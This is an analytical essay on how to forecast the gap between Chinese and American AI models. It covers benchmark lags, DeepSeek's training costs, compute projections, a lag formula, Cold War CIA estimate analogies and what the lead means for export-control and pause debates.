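A measure can be correct when it is published and still be a bad guide to the next few months. In mid-October 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best closed one by 12 points on the Artificial Analysis index. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that the testing firm expected Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro to cut the gap to three points. *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models. All three figures can be right, because the gap narrowed when a Chinese company released a model and widened again when American companies released theirs.

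A measure used for forecasting must be more than accurate. Economists use building permits to predict how many houses will be built. The number of permits changes before construction does because builders need a permit before they start. It has a stable relation to construction because most permits lead to a house, and it is hard to inflate because hardly anyone applies for a permit just to raise the count.

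No measure of AI capability has all of these properties. Chip counts change before models are released, but labs with similar numbers of chips have built very different models. China's lag behind the United States has been fairly steady, but it changes only after a model is released. Token counts jump when users switch from chatbots to agents.

A forecast should also be more accurate than assuming the gap will stay the same. On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, so that assumption gives a gap of about seven months next year. Most well-known forecasts were less accurate than this.

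### The $6 million model

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and put the training cost at $5.576 million, which it calculated by multiplying 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. In January 2025 it released R1, which it had built by training V3 to reason. According to State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics test on which OpenAI's o1 scored 79.2%. On January 27, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and the company lost almost $600 billion of market value, the largest one-day loss by any company up to then.

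DeepSeek stated in its technical report that its cost figure for V3 covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also omits salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, which would have cost about $60 million to buy at $30,000 each. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that the company had spent well over $500 million on chips altogether.

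Many readers compared the $6 million cost of one training run with the billions that American companies were spending on data centers, which are used for far more than one run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a fairer comparison that month, writing that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. By that estimate, V3 cost perhaps a fifth or a tenth as much as an American model from half a year earlier. That is a real achievement, but the cost of reaching a given level of capability was falling quickly everywhere. Amodei favors export controls, so he had a reason to play the episode down.

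Investors inferred that AI would need fewer chips, but The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* reports that demand for computing power climbed as reasoning models caught on, partly because of DeepSeek's own. Economists call this the Jevons paradox, in which people may use so much more of something when it becomes cheaper that total spending rises. Nvidia's shares had recovered their losses by June.

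Other readers inferred that export controls had failed, which is harder to judge. Nvidia could legally sell H800s to China until October 2023, so V3 was weak evidence about the stricter rules that followed. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next major model. V4 came out 15 months after R1, and DeepSeek admitted that it lacked the chips to serve V4 Pro to most customers, as Chris McGuire noted for the Council on Foreign Relations. American officials asserted that DeepSeek had trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips. The controls seem to have slowed DeepSeek without stopping it.

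McGuire observed that V4 got a much more muted reaction than R1. V4 trailed the American frontier by six to nine months. R1 arrived about four months after OpenAI's first reasoning model, a lag at the short end of the range Epoch AI measured for Chinese models. The market reactions differed by hundreds of billions of dollars, although the lags differed by only a few months.

### How the forecasts did

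In April 2025, Lennart Heim predicted in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* that Chinese models would probably match American ones by the end of the year. On Epoch AI's index, the gap never fell below four months. CAISI found DeepSeek's models behind the best American ones in September and Kimi K2 Thinking behind them in November. By Arena's ratings, however, the prediction had come true two months before Heim made it, because R1 briefly matched the top American model in February, as The Next Web (2026) notes.

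The rest of Heim's argument has held up well. He expected the United States to keep a large advantage in total compute and warned that a snapshot of model scores would distract people from it.

In October 2025, Air Street Press (2025), which publishes an annual report on AI, predicted that a Chinese lab would top a global leaderboard within a year. It had just graded its previous predictions at five out of ten. On its website, State of AI, the project defines success as taking first place on a broad ranking, such as Arena or the Artificial Analysis index, and holding it through routine updates. A win on one narrow task would not count. Setting these criteria in advance makes the forecast much easier to grade.

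The reasoning behind the prediction was weaker. The website concludes from R1's narrow wins over o1 that overtaking had become a matter of release timing. But the mathematics test has 30 problems, so R1's margin of 0.6 points was about a fifth of one problem. At the time of *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026), Anthropic led the Artificial Analysis index and Google led Arena. Kimi K3 had taken first place in July on Arena's front-end coding tests, the kind of narrow win that the website had ruled out.

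Trend lines improve on snapshots because they use more than one model. In May 2026, readers who extended the Chinese line on CAISI's chart projected that a Chinese model would reach GPT-5.5's level around February 2027. To meet that date, China would have to close DeepSeek V4 Pro's 460-point deficit in about ten months. That is 46 points a month, which would raise its models' odds of solving a given task by about 30% each month.

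That forecast now looks too slow. Kimi K3 passed GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index in July and came within about a point of it on Epoch AI's measure, and K3.1 Pro is stronger than K3. But CAISI's assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so the forecast can't yet be checked on the scale it was made for.

Trends fitted to the same models can also give opposite forecasts on different indexes. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* extended both countries' trends in July 2026. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index they would never catch up. On Epoch AI's index, they would reach the level of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview around March 2027, with a 90% interval from late December to mid-June, but American models would have improved further by then.

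A single model can change the slope of a trend. Anthropic's trend on Epoch AI's index was 25 points a year with Mythos Preview included and 18 without it, and the score for Mythos Preview was an estimate. Forecasts can also fail because the trend changes. Extending Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models from September 2024 to April 2026 would have produced a forecast about 13 points too low.

Commentators both underestimated and overestimated Chinese labs around the release of Kimi K3. About a week before the release, SemiAnalysis wrote that Chinese labs were "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier," according to The Decoder. The day after it, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared America's commanding lead gone. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the gap had shrunk to "something approaching a matter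 of weeks," according to Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026).

Fedasiuk was right about the Artificial Analysis index, where K3 was five to seven weeks behind. Five days later, UK AISI and CAISI reported that K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 had fallen from third place to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index by mid-September. SemiAnalysis was literally right too, because K3 did not pass the best American models, but someone who relied on its statement would have expected a much weaker model.

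In *On Kimi K3*, the newsletter writer thezvi pointed out that K3's preliminary score on Epoch AI's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line. A forecaster who had ignored the news and extended that line would have predicted the score very well.

Forecasts for a single skill are riskier. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) recalls that Amodei said in May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. K3 was about six months behind, at the low end of his range. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro, released in October, was only about four months behind, though another estimate from that month was still six or seven months.

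### Two compute forecasts

Europe 2031, a scenario project, assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from about 11% to 15% by 2031. Epoch AI projects that Huawei, which will produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, could produce only around 1% as much in 2028. Both forecasts can come true because the first measures China's share of all AI compute, while the second compares Huawei's output with Nvidia's.

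Europe 2031 measures compute in gigawatts. It projects that the world total will grow from about 30 gigawatts to about 370, which would take China from roughly 3.4 gigawatts (11.5% of the total) to 56 (15%). But at the start of 2026, China's 11.5% of the world's gigawatts provided 5% of the world's rated computing speed, so a Chinese gigawatt delivered about 40% as much speed as one elsewhere. If that ratio stays the same, a 15% share of gigawatts in 2031 would provide about 6.7% of the speed. If the ratio halves, China's share of speed would fall to about 3.5%, even as its share of gigawatts rises. Halving is plausible, since Nvidia says its newest chips do 5.4 times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation.

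Epoch AI's projection covers only Huawei's yearly output, so it leaves out Nvidia chips that Chinese companies buy or smuggle. It also varies with memory supply, since the 4% figure for 2026 relies on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, while the 1% figure assumes that only Chinese memory is available.

Epoch AI's own figures show that the fall isn't caused by a decline in Chinese manufacturing. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei and gets nearly three times as much computing from each gigabyte, for a combined advantage of about 200 to one. By 2028 Nvidia would have 11 times as much memory and get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, for an advantage of about 100 to one. Huawei's output from domestic memory would therefore double relative to Nvidia's, from 0.5% to 1%.

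Smuggling could change this. If Huawei smuggled ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's. The forecast therefore depends largely on how well governments enforce the rules. Europe 2031 assumes 15%, a figure taken from another group's forthcoming work, so readers have less to check.

### Ten times the chips and a few months' lead

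Chinese models are months behind American ones, although a compute deficit of roughly ten to one might lead one to expect a gap of many years. American companies own about 14 times as much AI compute as Chinese companies, while Epoch AI's customs data, which go back to 2022, give a ratio of about seven to one.

Much of the puzzle disappears once growth enters the calculation. Suppose both countries' compute grows by a factor *g* each year, and better methods cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor *a* each year. If both countries know the same methods and the leader has *k* times as much compute, the follower's lag in years is

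ln k / (ln g + ln a)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so take *g* as 3. Taking *a* as 3 as well is a guess, though not an unusual one. A tenfold deficit then gives a lag of 12.6 months. After adding smuggled chips, smaller Chinese chipmakers and chips rented abroad, the deficit is closer to four to one, which gives 7.6 months. Epoch AI's average is seven.

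The agreement is partly luck, because the formula assumes that each country's best lab gets the same share of its country's chips. But the formula does show why a country with far less hardware can be only modestly behind. When effective compute grows ninefold a year, a tenfold gap takes about a year to close at that rate.

K3's lag of around five months on Epoch AI's index was still a little shorter than the formula predicts. One reason may be that following is easier than leading. This would also explain why Chinese models get close without passing, since a follower has less to learn from the leader once it has almost caught up.

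Distillation is another candidate, and events in autumn 2026 partly tested it. According to 佘, Anthropic strengthened its defenses against distillation, and Chinese labs then released no flagship models for about two months. Many people took this gap as proof that the labs had depended on copying. Moonshot then released K3.1 Pro with the defenses still in place. This is only weak evidence against the strongest version of that claim, because Franzen describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of K3, so Moonshot had done most of the training before the defenses tightened.

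Moonshot credits K3's gains to its own designs, including a new optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) and a form of attention (the mechanism that relates each token to the others) that needs less compute. The Decoder quotes Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, as saying that distillation alone cannot explain K3's results. SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that a talented small team had made up for much of the compute deficit and that Chinese companies can easily rent chips abroad.

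The last explanation is that the lag is longer than it looks, because labs may train toward public tests. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* found that Chinese labs had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since late 2025, despite having fewer chips. Selection may explain part of this, because the comparison uses the two Chinese labs that improved fastest.

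These explanations fit the present about equally well, but their predictions differ more if AI starts to speed up AI research. That has begun to some extent. Benaich reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured work on model research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, with people setting the tasks.

| Why the lag is short | What to expect if AI speeds up AI research |
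|---|---|
| Following is cheaper than leading | The lag grows if leading labs keep their best models and methods private |
| Distillation | The lag holds while labs sell access to models that are good at research, and grows if they stop |
| Efficient methods | The lag holds at first, then grows, because the country with more chips can run more AI researchers |
| Tests flatter the follower | The real lag was already longer, and new private tests reveal it |

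A backward-looking lag would be slow to reflect any of this. Suppose a tenfold compute deficit gives a lag of 12.6 months, AI then doubles the rate at which American labs improve their methods, from threefold to sixfold a year, and none of the extra progress leaks to China.

| | American advantage in effective compute | Lag looking back | Time for China to reach the current American level |
|---|---|---|---|
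| At the start | 10 to 1 | 12.6 months | 12.6 months |
| After one year | 20 to 1 | 12.6 months | 16.4 months |
| After two years | 40 to 1 | 15.3 months | 20.1 months |

After a year the American advantage has doubled, but the usual measure of lag hasn't changed, because Chinese models are still reaching levels that American models reached before the speed-up began. Someone tracking only the lag would conclude that nothing had happened.

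Secrecy would make the problem worse, because the publicly visible lag could shrink while the actual lag grew. McGuire suggested as early as April 2026 that the gap might be widening because American companies were using AI to develop AI.

### What the Cold War estimates got wrong

The CIA faced a similar problem with the Soviet military. It estimated what the Soviet armed forces would cost the United States to field by counting soldiers and weapons and valuing them at American wages and prices. By the late 1970s, its estimates of Soviet military spending were 40% to 50% higher than American spending.

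Franklyn Holzman, an economist at Tufts University, criticized the CIA's estimates of Soviet military spending in a 1980 article in *International Security*, "Are the Soviets Really Outspending the U.S. on Defense?" The Soviet army relied on conscripts who earned almost nothing, but the CIA valued them at American volunteers' pay, another example of the Gerschenkron effect. Whenever Congress raised military pay, measured Soviet spending went up, even if the Soviet army hadn't changed.

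The CIA also made the comparison in rubles, which gave a smaller Soviet lead. Holzman thought even that lead was too large. Soviet factories couldn't have built much of America's advanced equipment at any price, so the ruble figures undervalued it. The same problem arises when an analyst prices a Chinese lab's output against an American model that can do tasks the lab's own models can't.

In 1976 the CIA roughly doubled its estimate of the share of Soviet output that went to defense, from 6–8% to 11–13%, because it had learned that Soviet weapons cost more rubles than it had thought. This meant that Soviet factories were less efficient than the agency had believed, not that the army was larger, but some people in Washington treated the revision as evidence of a bigger threat. In 1983 the agency concluded that Soviet weapons purchases had barely grown since 1976, so forecasts that extended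 the earlier growth had been wrong for years.

Forecasters can make the same mistake with DeepSeek's costs. Learning that the company spent over $500 million on chips, not $6 million, should lower one's opinion of its efficiency, but it doesn't change V3's test scores.

"The Power of Nations," by the political scientist Michael Beckley (*International Security*, 2018), argues more broadly that most measures of national power are gross measures, which count a country's total output or soldiers without subtracting what it needs to feed, police and protect its own people. China had the world's largest economy for much of the nineteenth century but still lost wars to Britain and Japan, because most of its output went to keeping a huge, poor population alive. Beckley proposed multiplying GDP by GDP per person as a rough measure of net resources, and found that it predicted the winners of past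 wars and disputes better than gross measures did.

Compute can be treated the same way. Suppose country A has 15 million H100-equivalents and uses two-thirds of them to serve customers, while country B has 3 million and uses five-sixths. A has 5 million left for research and B has 0.5 million, so A's advantage is five to one in total compute but ten to one in compute left for research.

Open weights can reverse this. If B's labs publish their models and let foreign cloud companies serve the customers, B might need only half its chips for serving, leaving 1.5 million. A's net advantage would then be a little over three to one. According to The Decoder, Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI, thinks Chinese labs release their weights partly because they lack the chips to serve customers themselves. OpenAI competes with those labs, and the claim is hard to check because nobody publishes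 how Chinese labs divide their compute.

### When the measure becomes the target

A measure can stop predicting well once people's money or careers depend on it. For years, Chinese local governments paid inventors to obtain patents, and in 2021 the national patent office told them to phase out the payments by 2025. A forecaster who used patent counts to predict technical strength would have been counting some patents that existed because of the payments.

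Export rules have the same effect on chips. The 2022 American rules limited how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. Nvidia complied with the H800, which had slower connections but the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so it counts as a full H100-equivalent. The 2023 rules limited arithmetic speed, and Nvidia responded with the H20. A chart of Chinese compute in H100-equivalents would show a sharp fall from the H800 to the H20, which overstates how much harder it became to run a model.

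China's target of 9,800 EFLOPS by 2030 could distort purchases in the opposite direction. An official who has to meet it will want the most arithmetic speed per yuan, even if slow data transfer then leaves the chips idle. The target is also easy to meet, because official capacity grew about 2.8-fold in the year to June 2026 and at that pace would reach 9,800 EFLOPS around the end of 2027. Meeting it would therefore be weak evidence that Chinese AI was ahead of schedule.

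Companies also have reasons to aim at leaderboards. According to thezvi, Moonshot told investors after K3's success that it planned to sell shares in Hong Kong within six months. A company about to go public gains from choosing tests its model does well on. American labs have the same incentive, and either side could have gained under Air Street Press's forecast by optimizing its models for Arena.

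### How a lead in months enters policy arguments

McGuire argued in April 2026 that export controls had helped produce a seven-month American lead, and that closing the loopholes could extend it to years. After K3, The Decoder described new doubts about whether the controls worked at all. Both arguments are based on the size of the lag, but judging the controls' effect also requires knowing what the lag would have been without them, which nobody can observe.

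The formula gives a rough estimate of what tighter controls could do. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, doubling the American advantage from ten to one to 20 to one would add less than four months to the lead. A two-year lead would require an advantage of about 80 to one. But McGuire also wants to restrict chipmaking tools and access to American models, which would slow China's growth. If China's deficit widened every year, the United States could eventually gain the lead he has in mind.

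Both supporters and opponents of selling advanced chips to China can cite the size of the chip gap. When the Trump administration announced in December 2025 that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, McGuire argued against the sales in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, citing Huawei's weakness. An H200 has the same rated speed as an H100, so a million of them would exceed the 880,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei will make in 2026. People who favor sales can reply that a lead this large makes it safe to sell older chips, and that selling them keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia. McGuire's argument is stronger on capacity, because the scarcer China's own chips are, the more each imported one adds.

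The lead also matters to people who want to slow AI development. If the United States is seven months ahead, American labs could in principle spend some of that time on safety without being overtaken. Someone who thinks the lead is only weeks will see no time for that. So opponents of a slowdown have a reason to prefer small estimates of the lead, and supporters have a reason to prefer large ones. The politics of export controls can give the same people the opposite incentive.

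A seven-month average lag is a poor guide to how long a safe pause could be. The lag Epoch AI estimated was as short as four months at times, and the lag in hacking, which worries governments most, may differ from the lag in general ability. The relevant number is the forward-looking lag, which was 11 months for Mythos Preview. That estimate assumes that Chinese progress would continue at the same pace during an American pause. Chinese labs would slow down if they depend on following American labs, since they would run out of things to follow, but not if they depend on their own methods.

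A pause that stopped only new releases would shrink the public lag month by month, even if American labs kept improving their models in private. A pause that stopped training would also shrink the true lead. Outside observers would see the public gap close in the same way in both cases.
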